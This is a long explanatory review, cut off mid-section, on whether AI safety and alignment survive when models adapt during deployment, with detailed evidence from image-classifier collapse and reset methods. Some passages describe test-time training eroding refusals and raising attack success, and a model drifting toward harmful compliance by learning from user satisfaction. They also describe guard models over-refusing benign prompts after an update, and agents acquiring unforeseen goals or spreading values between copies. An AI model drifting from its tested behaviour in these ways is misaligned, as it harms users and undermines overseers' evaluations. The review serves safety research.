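# Does alignment survive when AI models adapt during deployment?

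## How a deployed model can change, and what it would mean for alignment to survive

Deployment-time adaptation is any change in an AI system's weights, cache or memory that results from what the system encounters during use. Most developers still train and test a model, then serve everyone the same fixed weights until the next release. But parts of a system can keep changing after release. Many chatbots now store notes about their users, an image classifier in a car can adjust itself as snow begins to fall, and a language model can take a few training steps on a hard question before answering it.

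In the modest sense that experiments can measure, alignment means behaving as the developer intends. The usual test, which developers run before release, is whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Whether this behaviour lasts once the system changes depends on which part changes, what causes the change, and which behaviour is being considered.

### Weights, and the habit of freezing them

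The weights of a neural network are the numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets them by small corrections. The developer chooses a loss, a score that is high when the output is bad (when a language model gave low probability to the word that really came next, for instance), and computes its gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

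θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. The formula has no separate term for truth or safety. If the loss omits a property, a step may or may not damage it, and only testing can show whether it did.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026) describes the standard way to train a language model, which is to pre-train it on internet-scale data and then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs), to produce desirable behaviour. Refusals come largely from post-training, which puts safety into the weights themselves, as *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) warns in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that no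 firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". An update aimed at a skill can therefore also overwrite a refusal.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates why this matters with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Developers train CodeBot, freeze its weights, check that it won't write malware, and release it. Users then work with those same weights for months while the developers collect feedback for a second version, which they will also test. If CodeBot's weights instead updated whenever a user accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion, by month six its users would have a model that no evaluator had seen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stresses that benchmark reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights.

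There are still good reasons to want the second CodeBot. The frozen one, trained in January, has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a team's code even after a hundred corrections.

### Three places where learning can happen

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) defines a frozen system as one whose internal state *z* never changes. This state can include earlier messages, memories and weights. The paper treats each output as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on *z* and the current input. In a frozen system, the same question therefore has the same distribution of possible answers for every user on every date, although individual answers may differ by chance.

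They sort departures from this ideal into three levels, according to where the learning happens.

In in-context learning, the system accumulates information over a conversation and loses it when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and consult later, such as a chatbot's memory feature, a folder of instructions that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has written for itself, or a searchable collection of documents. The weights stay fixed in both cases. In parameter-based learning, the weights themselves change in response to experience, or sometimes the architecture around them does. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and ordinary new releases because they consider neither to be continuous and autonomous. That distinction is less clear when a company retrains on live feedback at short intervals.

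The research literature has its own names for particular mechanisms, and they fit the three levels only roughly.

| Mechanism | What changes | How long the change lasts | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Context window | One session | One user |
| Chat memory or agent notes | External store | Until someone deletes it | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
| Cache in an image model | Stored features and guesses | While the model processes a stream of inputs | Anyone whose inputs pass through that copy |
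| Test-time adaptation | Some or all weights, or a learned prompt | One batch, or the whole stream | Anyone whose inputs pass through that copy |
| Test-time training | Weights | Usually one request | Usually one user |
| Online learning | Weights | Carried into every later update | Often all users |

Test-time adaptation developed mostly in work on image classifiers. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the continual form of the problem, in which a trained model receives batches of unlabelled images from conditions that shift without warning, and must adapt while making predictions. The model usually gets one update per batch and has no access to its original training data. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same set-up to text, using the example of a model trained on film reviews that then has to handle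 reviews of restaurants and books.

A cache gets a similar result without a gradient step. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves features of the images the model has processed, along with its predictions for them, and uses these pairs to refine later predictions. Because the weights don't change, this is storage-based learning, although the cache holds vectors rather than sentences like those in a chatbot's memory.

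Test-time training is hard to classify. The model takes a few gradient steps on the prompt or on related examples, then answers. Antonelli and colleagues call it standard practice to restore the original weights afterward. On their project page, Pacchiardi and colleagues list test-time training as parameter-based learning, yet they define that level by changes that persist across sessions. Test-time training does change the weights, but its short duration makes it seem more like adaptation within a conversation.

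An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes. Stores have limits too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequences of language tasks. Methods that rewrote the prompt fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later ones. Online reinforcement learning adapted best to changed knowledge, though noisy rewards disrupted it. Developers who want a system that keeps up with the world therefore have a reason to update the weights, despite the safety argument for leaving them alone.

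### How far a change travels

Dong and colleagues distinguish episodic adaptation, which treats each batch independently, from online adaptation, which builds on everything that came before. The difference matters for safety. If the system discards its changes after each request, a bad update spoils only one answer, but if changes accumulate, the model then learns from guesses it made while damaged. Maharana and colleagues name this error accumulation as one of the two main risks of the continual setting, in which the model starts from its trained weights and never returns to them. The other is forgetting what it knew before deployment. In extreme cases, accumulated errors can make an image classifier collapse and give nearly every picture the same label.

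Discarding changes after each request limits how long a fault lasts, but it does not protect against the fault during that request. If three gradient steps lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, the user still has the answer after the weights are restored.

Updates also differ in whom they affect. In-context learning naturally stays with one user, while Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stores and weight changes can be either separate for each user or centralised. Neither arrangement is plainly safer. Chan raises for discussion a scenario in which half of all adults have a personal assistant that continually learns about their lives. That would mean billions of diverging systems, and no institute could test them one by one. A single shared model would be the only system to test, but what it learns from one person can alter how it treats everybody else.

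### Learning when nobody supplies the answers

In ordinary training, a person has labeled the data, for example by recording that a picture shows a cat or that a reply is acceptable. A deployed system rarely has such labels, so something else must guide how it changes.

The commonest choice in test-time adaptation is the model's own confidence, which researchers measure by entropy. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) gives the standard formula:

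H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over all the classes *c*, and p(c) is the probability that the model assigns to each. If a classifier choosing between cat, dog and fox gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the entropy is about 1.09 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum for three classes. If it gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy falls to about 0.39. Entropy minimisation takes gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident, as in the second case.

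*WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual motivation for minimising entropy: many changes of conditions, such as mild fog, lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. If the model still predicts "cat" in fog, making it more confident in that prediction helps it adjust. For the same reason, most methods learn only from inputs on which entropy is already low. But entropy doesn't depend on which class the model favours. A classifier that is 90 per cent sure a cat is a fox has the same entropy, 0.39, as one that is 90 per cent sure it is a cat, and minimisation will make either of them more confident. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that confident predictions are better ones, and cites earlier work in which low-entropy inputs still proved to be poor guides.

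A pseudo-label is the model's own guess, used as if it were the correct answer. To make the guesses steadier, many systems keep two copies of the model. The teacher supplies pseudo-labels, the student trains to match them, and the teacher then absorbs a little of the student. Liu and colleagues write the traditional version of this last step as

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

If α is 0.99, for example, the teacher moves a hundredth of the way towards the student at each update. This damps random errors well, but a persistent error still builds up, because after a hundred updates the original weights make up only about 37 per cent of the teacher.

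User reactions, unlike both of these, come from outside the model. A product can record whether people accept a suggestion, press a thumbs-up button or ask again. These signals measure satisfaction, but a satisfied user may have received a wrong or dangerous answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a thought experiment to show how this could go wrong without an attacker. Users object when a model refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate need. Complying usually satisfies them, so a model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less over thousands of conversations. No measurements support this scenario, but each step in it is ordinary.

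Entropy and pseudo-labels describe the model's own output, and user reactions show how someone felt about it. None of them measures whether the output was right or safe. This is often acceptable in image research, which mostly studies cases where the correct label stays the same and only the appearance changes. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to such cases, and contrast them with a road surface whose features mean "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather. Harmful requests can be like the road surface, because the same words may deserve an answer when one person sends them and a refusal when another does. Becoming more confident won't help a model tell the two apart.

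### Accuracy, refusals and goals

Saying that a model "survives" adaptation may mean that it keeps its accuracy, its refusals or its broader goals, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others.

Most of the older research measures only accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. An image classifier's failures can show how a system goes wrong when it learns from its own guesses, but they can't show what happens to a chatbot's safety training, because a classifier has no refusals to lose. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities, meaning what a system can do, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and they count refusal patterns and honesty as propensities. They call the erosion of safety properties over time "guardrail degradation". It can happen while capabilities hold steady or improve. For example, Chan cites the finding that fine-tuning on common,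 harmless datasets can weaken a language model's safety training.

A model's broader goals, meaning what it pursues across situations, including those nobody wrote a test for, are harder to identify. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, proposes three ways these goals could change after release. First, the jobs an agent learns from may reward bad habits, much as people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time. Second, an agent that reflects on conflicts between its values may resolve them in a way its developers did not foresee, then store the conclusion. Third, values may spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memories or weight updates. The essay rates these problems as much more serious where updates are unbounded, so that the system can drift any distance from the version evaluators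 tested, and where nobody can read the updates.

These arguments are about systems that mostly do not exist yet. The closest evidence comes from deliberate training, where a narrow change has sometimes had wide effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe one model that became more likely to mention goblins after being rewarded for a "Nerdy" conversational style, and others that misbehaved much more broadly after being fine-tuned on specific kinds of misbehaviour. Such cases are a reason not to treat a stable refusal rate as proof that a model's other behaviour hasn't changed.

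### Putting numbers on refusals

Refusals are the easiest of the three to count in a language model. Researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually a second language model, classify each response. The attack success rate is the share of requests the model fulfils, and the refusal rate is the share it declines.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests before adaptation. It declines 96 and fulfils 4, so its refusal rate is 96 per cent and its attack success rate is 4 per cent. After adaptation it declines 70, fulfils 20 and produces gibberish for the other 10. Its refusal rate is now 70 per cent and its attack success rate is 20 per cent. The two no longer add up to 100 because gibberish is neither a refusal nor a fulfilled request. Training on a single prompt can break a model's output in ways that lead a judge to score it as a successful attack.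 Antonelli and colleagues count broken responses as safe, and found that standard judges otherwise overstated attack success by up to 13 percentage points.

They also report how often at least one of ten attempts at the same request succeeds, which is the rate that matters for a persistent user. It can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, ten attempts will produce at least one for about 40 per cent of requests.

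A model that refuses everything scores 0 per cent for attack success and 100 per cent for refusal, but it is useless. Evidence that an update has kept a model safe must therefore include how often the updated model refuses harmless requests. *Membrane* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests on behalf of another system, on a small set of interactions that included attacks. Afterwards, guards built on the model Qwen3-8B refused 52.5 per cent of plainly benign prompts in one standard test. In a harder test, another guard, LlamaGuard-3, wrongly refused 18.7 per cent of prompts before the update and 85.1 per cent after it.

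## Image classifiers that train on their own confidence and collapse

The best-documented failures of deployment-time adaptation come from image classifiers. Researchers have run these classifiers on streams of millions of images and used the correct labels only to score them. They could therefore measure quite precisely when an adapting classifier became worse than one left unchanged. Much of this work builds on a method called Tent.

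### How Tent works

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed adapting a classifier using only its weights and the unlabelled images it has to classify. The method minimises the entropy of the classifier's predictions. They chose entropy as the loss because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and error. Lowering entropy might therefore lower error too.

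Tent leaves more than 99 per cent of the weights alone. It changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a network in a steady range. For each channel (one of the features that the network computes from an image), such a layer calculates

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

A normalisation layer standardises each channel by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, then scales the result by γ and shifts it by β. In an ordinary deployed classifier, all four values come from training. Tent recomputes μ and σ from each new batch of images and takes one gradient step on γ and β to reduce the entropy of its predictions on that batch. By default, the classifier gives its answers before the gradient step, so the step affects predictions only from the next batch onward.

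Tent greatly reduced errors on corrupted images. ImageNet-C is a standard test made from 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five severities. Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent from recomputing μ and σ without gradient steps. On CIFAR-10-C, a smaller test with ten classes, error at the worst severity fell from 40.8 per cent without adaptation to 14.3 per cent with Tent, although recomputing μ and σ accounted for most of that drop.

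Wang and colleagues also reported failures. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent. Updating all the weights, instead of just γ and β, never performed better than the unadapted model.

### What the loss rewards

If a two-class classifier gives a photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat and 0.3 of being a dog, the entropy of its prediction is about 0.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a lower entropy, about 0.33 nats, so the update pushes the prediction towards them.

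The direction of the push follows from a short calculation. A network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. If z is the cat logit minus the dog logit, the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises z when z is positive and lowers z when z is negative. The class that is ahead gets further ahead, whether or not it is correct.

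Wang and colleagues saw that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. They relied on batches to prevent this, because γ and β apply to every image in a batch and can't be tuned to just one. But the predictions for a batch of 64 images have zero entropy whether the classifier is certain of the right label for each or certain that all 64 are cats.

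Entropy minimisation can improve accuracy even when all of the classifier's initial guesses are wrong, so it does not work only because most confident guesses are right. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed every image that the classifier initially got right, leaving Tent with only mistaken guesses to learn from. Accuracy on separate images still improved by 10.50 per cent, compared with 12.38 per cent when no images were removed.

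The proposed explanation involves embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents images internally. Minimising entropy pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the embeddings of the training images, and accuracy rises. After many steps the clusters are still tight but have drifted away from the training images, and accuracy falls. Clustering improved in both phases in more than 98 per cent of cases, so tight clusters are no evidence that the classifier is still accurate.

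*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on medical images, found that a change in conditions can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Minimising entropy then reinforces the wrong grouping.

### Three routes to a single answer

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded the gradients of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, as it adapted to photographs with random noise. At medium severity, the gradients stayed about the same size and the model worked. At the highest severity, they suddenly grew, then shrank almost to zero, while the model gave more and more images the same label. They attribute this collapse to unreliable images that produce very large gradients. One such image can change γ and β a lot, which affects how the model processes every later image.

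The fall to zero fits the formula above. As p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero, and so does the slope. A collapsed classifier is certain about every prediction, so training on this loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

A classifier can also lower the entropy of its predictions by making its logits larger. In the cat example, z is about 0.85. Multiplying both logits by 2.6 raises z to 2.2 and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, although the classifier has learned nothing about cats. This scaling alone leaves every predicted class the same, so the loss falls while accuracy doesn't change.

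Accuracy falls when the outputs also align with one dominant class. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects as Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to images with heavy snow. The logits grew rapidly, and the average logit vector became larger relative to the individual vectors, which happens when different images produce similar outputs. They argue that discarding suspicious images can only partly solve the problem, because the model can still minimise entropy by giving the same confident answer for every remaining image.

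Collapse is also visible in the network's internal features. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these features duplicated one another. This redundancy stayed level or fell when adaptation succeeded and rose sharply when the model collapsed. Under severe corruption, the bias of a central feature towards particular classes also began to grow faster early in adaptation.

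### Small batches, sorted streams and weak models

Tent's original tests used favourable conditions, with images in shuffled batches that each had one type of corruption. A real camera may supply one image at a time, or film a hundred cars before a bicycle. Niu and colleagues tested Tent in such conditions in 2023, on three networks with different normalisation methods.

| Network and type of normalisation | Unadapted | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed |
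|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| ViT-Base, layer | 29.9 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 16.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.*

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent accuracy. Batch normalisation does worst because it estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch. One image is too small a sample, a batch full of cars gives estimates skewed towards cars, and a mixture of fog and blur gives values that suit neither. Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem because they work on each image separately, but the same loss can still lead to collapse.

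ViT-Base, a vision transformer, had good average results, but an operator who checked only those averages would have missed some failures. When images arrived one at a time, Tent raised the model's accuracy on most types of corruption but cut it from 6.7 to 1.0 per cent on one type of noise.

Weak models are especially prone to collapse because more of their guesses are wrong from the start. Chen and colleagues tested a small vision transformer that scored 1.8 per cent on noisy images before adaptation. When the images arrived sorted by class, Tent lowered the score to 0.3 per cent, and DeYO, a newer method that selects images more carefully, lowered it to 0.1 per cent.

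They also repeated the experiment of learning only from initial mistakes under harsher conditions, with the highest corruption severity, one image at a time, and five networks. DeYO averaged 44.0 per cent accuracy when it adapted to the full stream, but 29.8 per cent when it adapted only to images that the original model had misclassified, barely above the 29.0 per cent without adaptation. Adapting only to the misclassified images was worse than not adapting in 12 of 20 combinations of network and corruption group. The milder result in *The Entropy Enigma* came from medium noise, on which the classifier started at about 45 per cent accuracy. Learning from wrong guesses seems to be tolerable when the model's representation of the images is still mostly sound.

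Inputs with no correct label can also reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to pure random noise and then to foggy photographs, the accuracy of CETA, an entropy-based method, fell from 67.3 to 27.2 per cent.

### Seven and a half million images

An adapting model's early performance doesn't show how long it will last. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) observed in *RDumb* that the usual tests either restarted the model for each corruption or ended too soon to tell. They built a longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC).

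Each image in CCC has two corruptions. One fades while the other grows, as fog might turn to rain, in steps of 0.25 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. To keep difficulty steady, each run follows a path along which a fixed ResNet-50's accuracy stays near 34 per cent (Easy), 17 per cent (Medium) or 2 per cent (Hard). Finding these paths required testing the ResNet-50 on every combination of corruptions and severities, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. Each step supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the run's speed. Three difficulties, three speeds and three orderings make 27 runs, each of 7.5 million images, ten times the length of the previous standard.

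| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| μ and σ recomputed for each batch, no gradient steps | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL (teacher and student, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels) | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR (a relative of entropy, plus a penalty for uneven predictions) | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL (a loss found by meta-learning) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
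| CoTTA (teacher and student, restoring 0.1 per cent of weights per step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (entropy on confident and varied predictions only) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with an anchor to the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

*Average accuracy in per cent over nine runs at each difficulty.*

Seven of these methods carry gradient updates forward. With a ResNet-50, six of the seven averaged below the unadapted model on Medium and Hard, and five of those six also did on Easy. The seventh, EATA, did not fall below the unadapted model with this network, but it did with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5 per cent on Medium against 42.0 for the unadapted model, and 8.6 per cent on Hard against 22.0. Press and colleagues count any result below the unadapted model as collapse, a looser definition than giving nearly every image the same label. Scores of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent count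 as collapse under either definition.

The method that takes no gradient steps starts afresh with each batch, so it can't accumulate errors, and it beat the unadapted model at every difficulty. Adapting to new conditions was therefore evidently possible throughout the stream, and the other methods failed because they carried their updates forward.

This collapse did not show up in shorter tests. On the earlier benchmark of 750,000 images, ETA averaged 43.8 per cent accuracy, against 18.0 for the unadapted model, and showed no sign of decline. In a separate test on single corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly fell. Tests on small datasets can also miss the problem. Tent, for example, did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images.

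To find out why only some runs collapse, Press and colleagues built a toy classifier for two clouds of points in a plane. With moderate noise, minimising entropy turned the classifier towards the direction that best separates the clouds, and it stayed there. With strong noise across that direction, the classifier first turned towards it, then continued past it towards the direction in which the noise spreads the points most widely. Points far from the boundary receive confident predictions, which lower the loss whether the distance is due to noise or to class.

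The toy model also predicted that the adapted weights would keep growing. They did in a real run, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would have given no warning.

### How small errors add up

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed the accumulation of errors with a classifier simple enough for exact mathematics. Each input is one number. Inputs of class 0 are normally distributed around 0 and those of class 1 around 2, both with variance 1, and the classes are equally common. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and gives every input the label that fits better. It then treats its own labels as correct and updates each mean:

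new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × average of the inputs just given that label

Left alone, this process is stable. To imitate a difficult stream, they flip some of the labels from 1 to 0. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. These inputs drag the estimated mean of class 0 upwards. If d is its remaining distance from the true mean of class 1, D is the distance between the two true means (here 2), and p₀ is the share of inputs in class 0, then in each step

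new d − old d ≤ α p₀ (D − old d/(1 − ε))

When the right-hand side is negative, which happens whenever ε is greater than 1 − d/D, the mean of class 0 must move closer to class 1. At the start d equals D, so any error begins the drift. Once the mean has moved from 0 to 0.2, further drift is certain only if ε exceeds 10 per cent, and at 0.6 the threshold is 30 per cent. A small, constant share of errors would therefore shift the mean a little but would not force it all the way to class 1.

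Collapse requires ε to keep rising, and adaptation can itself raise it. As the estimate for class 0 moves and widens, the model assigns more class 1 inputs to class 0, which shifts the estimate further. In the simulation, flipping 10 per cent of the correct class 1 labels at each step was enough to cause collapse. The model ended up assigning every input to class 0, with an estimated mean of 1 and variance of 2.

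The first errors in this model come from outside, and it learns from pseudo-labels instead of entropy, so it does not explain every collapse in the experiments above. The model predicts that classes lying close together should merge first. To check this, Hoang and colleagues examined a collapsed classifier that had used RoTTA, a teacher-student method, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10-C. It labelled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane".

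They had produced that collapse by running the models through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times, much as a surveillance camera records the same changes in light every day, with a few classes dominating each batch. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error was 24.6 per cent on the first pass, compared with 43.5 for the unadapted model. By the seventh pass RoTTA was worse than the unadapted model, and on the last its error was 70.3 per cent. On ImageNet-C another method, TRIBE, began at 63.6 per cent error and was still slightly better than the unadapted model after ten passes (79.8 against 82.0). Two passes later its error was 96.5 per cent, and it finished at 99.9. EATA, the method that had lasted on CCC with a ResNet-50, finished at 99.0 per cent. One method with no resets, ROID, stayed between 62 and 63 per cent throughout, but on CIFAR-10-C it was worse than the unadapted model from the first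 pass.

### Whether newer methods still collapse

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested five earlier methods on five networks, using a stream of 750,000 images that mixed all 15 corruptions. Only EATA beat the unadapted model on every network. On Swin-Tiny, a small transformer that scored 31.3 per cent unadapted, DeYO scored 29.0 per cent, COME (a method from 2025) 19.1 and Tent 6.7. Their own method, ZeroSiam, beat the unadapted model on all five networks, but the stream was a tenth as long as a CCC run.

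Work from 2026 still starts from the problem of collapse on long streams. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes resetting part of the network when its predictions become too concentrated on a few classes. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also identifies long, severe shifts such as CCC-Hard as a cause of collapse. Despite this, entropy minimisation remains popular because, as Maharana and colleagues explain, it adapts a model to new conditions quickly.

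### From accuracy to alignment

These classifiers lost the accuracy their developers had trained into them. The loss used after release did not measure accuracy, but accuracy rose for a while anyway, which made the method look safe. Restricting what could change did not help much. Tent adjusted less than 1 per cent of the weights and still reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.1 to 3.9 per cent on the easiest CCC streams. Models are also trained to refuse, and a label-free loss may not measure refusals either, so there is reason to expect that they could be lost in the same way.

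None of these experiments measured refusals, and collapse in a classifier is a poor model of how a chatbot would become unsafe. Users would quickly notice a chatbot that gave everyone the same reply. It would be more worrying if a language model stayed fluent and varied while gradually complying with a larger share of harmful requests.

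## Resets and anchors that keep image classifiers from collapsing

A classifier that adapts by entropy minimisation can collapse because each update builds on the last and nothing in the loss limits how far the weights drift. Most remedies use anchors, which hold the weights near a trusted earlier version during adaptation, or resets, which let the weights move and later restore the stored version. Storing that version takes little memory, since methods like Tent change only the normalisation layers and the operator needs to save only those.

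### Anchors: EATA and CoTTA

EATA adds a penalty to the entropy loss for moving away from the original weights:

L(θ) = entropy + β Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its value at release, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, estimated from the Fisher information. To compute it, the operator runs the original classifier on ordinary images, treats its predictions as labels, and averages the squared gradient of the loss for each weight. A weight is important if changing it slightly would noticeably alter the predictions on those images. If the gradient is typically 3 for weight A and 0.3 for weight B, their importances are 9 and 0.09, so the penalty for moving A is a hundred times the penalty for moving B equally far.

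Niu and colleagues ran EATA with the weight on its anchor penalty, β, set to 2,000 and a sample of 2,000 images. They note that an operator may not have such a sample. The penalty also slows adaptation. On a stream of 750,000 images, Press and colleagues measured 41.8 per cent accuracy for EATA and 43.8 per cent for ETA, the same method without the anchor.

On the much longer CCC streams, Press and colleagues found that EATA failed with a vision transformer even with a stronger penalty. Its success there with a ResNet-50 is uncertain, because when Lim and colleagues reran the hardest streams in their own code, EATA scored 0.8 per cent instead of 8.7, below the unadapted model's 1.3.

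CoTTA combines the usual slow-moving teacher with small random resets. The teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of each image to make its pseudo-labels even more stable. At every step, CoTTA also restores a random 0.1 per cent of the weights to their original values. Each weight is therefore reset about once every 1,000 steps on average, but in any 1,000 steps, about 37 per cent of the weights are not reset at all.

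These restorations did not save CoTTA on CCC, perhaps because a restored weight rejoins a network in which almost every other weight has drifted.

### RDumb's fixed schedule

RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed alongside CCC, adapts using ETA's loss and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps. With 64 images per step, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run. Between resets, it learns only from images whose predictions are fairly confident and differ from the average of earlier predictions.

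| Network and CCC difficulty | Unadapted | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Easy | 34.1 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-50, Medium | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, Hard | 1.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Vision transformer, Medium | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| Vision transformer, Hard | 22.0 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
| Swin transformer, Hard | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

*Average accuracy in per cent, as measured by Press and colleagues.*

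With a ResNet-50, RDumb beat all the more complex methods in the comparison. The clearest evidence that the resets themselves help comes from ETA, which uses the same loss without resets. ETA scored 1.1 per cent on the Medium streams, compared with 38.9 per cent for RDumb. But resetting on a schedule doesn't guarantee that adaptation is worthwhile. On the Hard streams, the Swin transformer did better without adaptation.

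### Resets that wait for a symptom

A fixed schedule ignores the state of the classifier. SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed, instead resets when entropy becomes abnormally low, because a collapsed classifier is almost certain of every answer. After each update it computes a moving average:

e ← 0.9e + 0.1E

SAR restores the original weights if the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the images just used falls below 0.2. With 1,000 classes, entropy can reach 6.9. A classifier that gives one class a probability of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent has an entropy of about 0.2.

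This reset is a backstop for two other measures. SAR first discards images with entropy above about 2.8. For the rest, it computes the gradient at slightly altered weights that give higher entropy, which steers the weights towards values where small changes affect entropy less. On a vision transformer receiving images sorted by class, those two measures gave an average accuracy of 54.5 per cent, and the reset raised it to 58.2. The whole gain came from two of the 15 corruptions, snow (from 19.7 to 49.1 per cent) and frost (from 22.1 to 48.3). On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, the reset did not change the average.

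SAR is only slightly slower than Tent, taking 115 seconds rather than 110 to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor. But SAR's reset alone can't fix a weak method. When Niu and colleagues added it to Tent, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 22.0 to 26.1 per cent, still below the 30.6 per cent it achieved without adapting.

#### Choosing when and which layers to reset

Lim and colleagues look for a different symptom, predictions that crowd into a few classes. Their adaptive and selective reset averages the logits over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p̄(c), and calculates the concentration:

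C = Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c)

This is entropy with the sign reversed, applied to the batch as a whole. For 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 when the average is spread evenly and close to 0 when one class takes everything. The method resets as soon as C rises above its own running average, C̄. The share of layers it resets is

r = r₀ + λ(C − C̄)

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Here r₀ is the minimum share and λ controls how quickly the share grows with the severity of the problem. The method counts layers from the output end, because earlier research had found that damage from wrong labels starts there. In a network with 15 layers, an r of 0.5 resets the last eight.

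The method adds a Fisher penalty to recover some of what a reset erases. The penalty pulls important weights towards an average of their adapted values, rather than towards their original values as EATA's does. Its strength depends on how often the adapted and original models' predictions differ, so the original model must also process every batch.

Lim and colleagues added their scheme to ROID, an existing method that blends the adapting weights with the original ones. On CCC-Hard, the combination reached 22.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 15.4 for ROID with RDumb's schedule. They report this gain of 6.8 percentage points as a relative improvement of 44 per cent. On CCC-Easy, the gain was 1.7 points. Both the timing of the resets and the choice of layers contributed. In a single Hard run, accuracy fell from 21.4 to 17.2 per cent when they reset at a fixed interval, and to 16.0 when every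 reset covered all the layers.

#### Triggers based on drift

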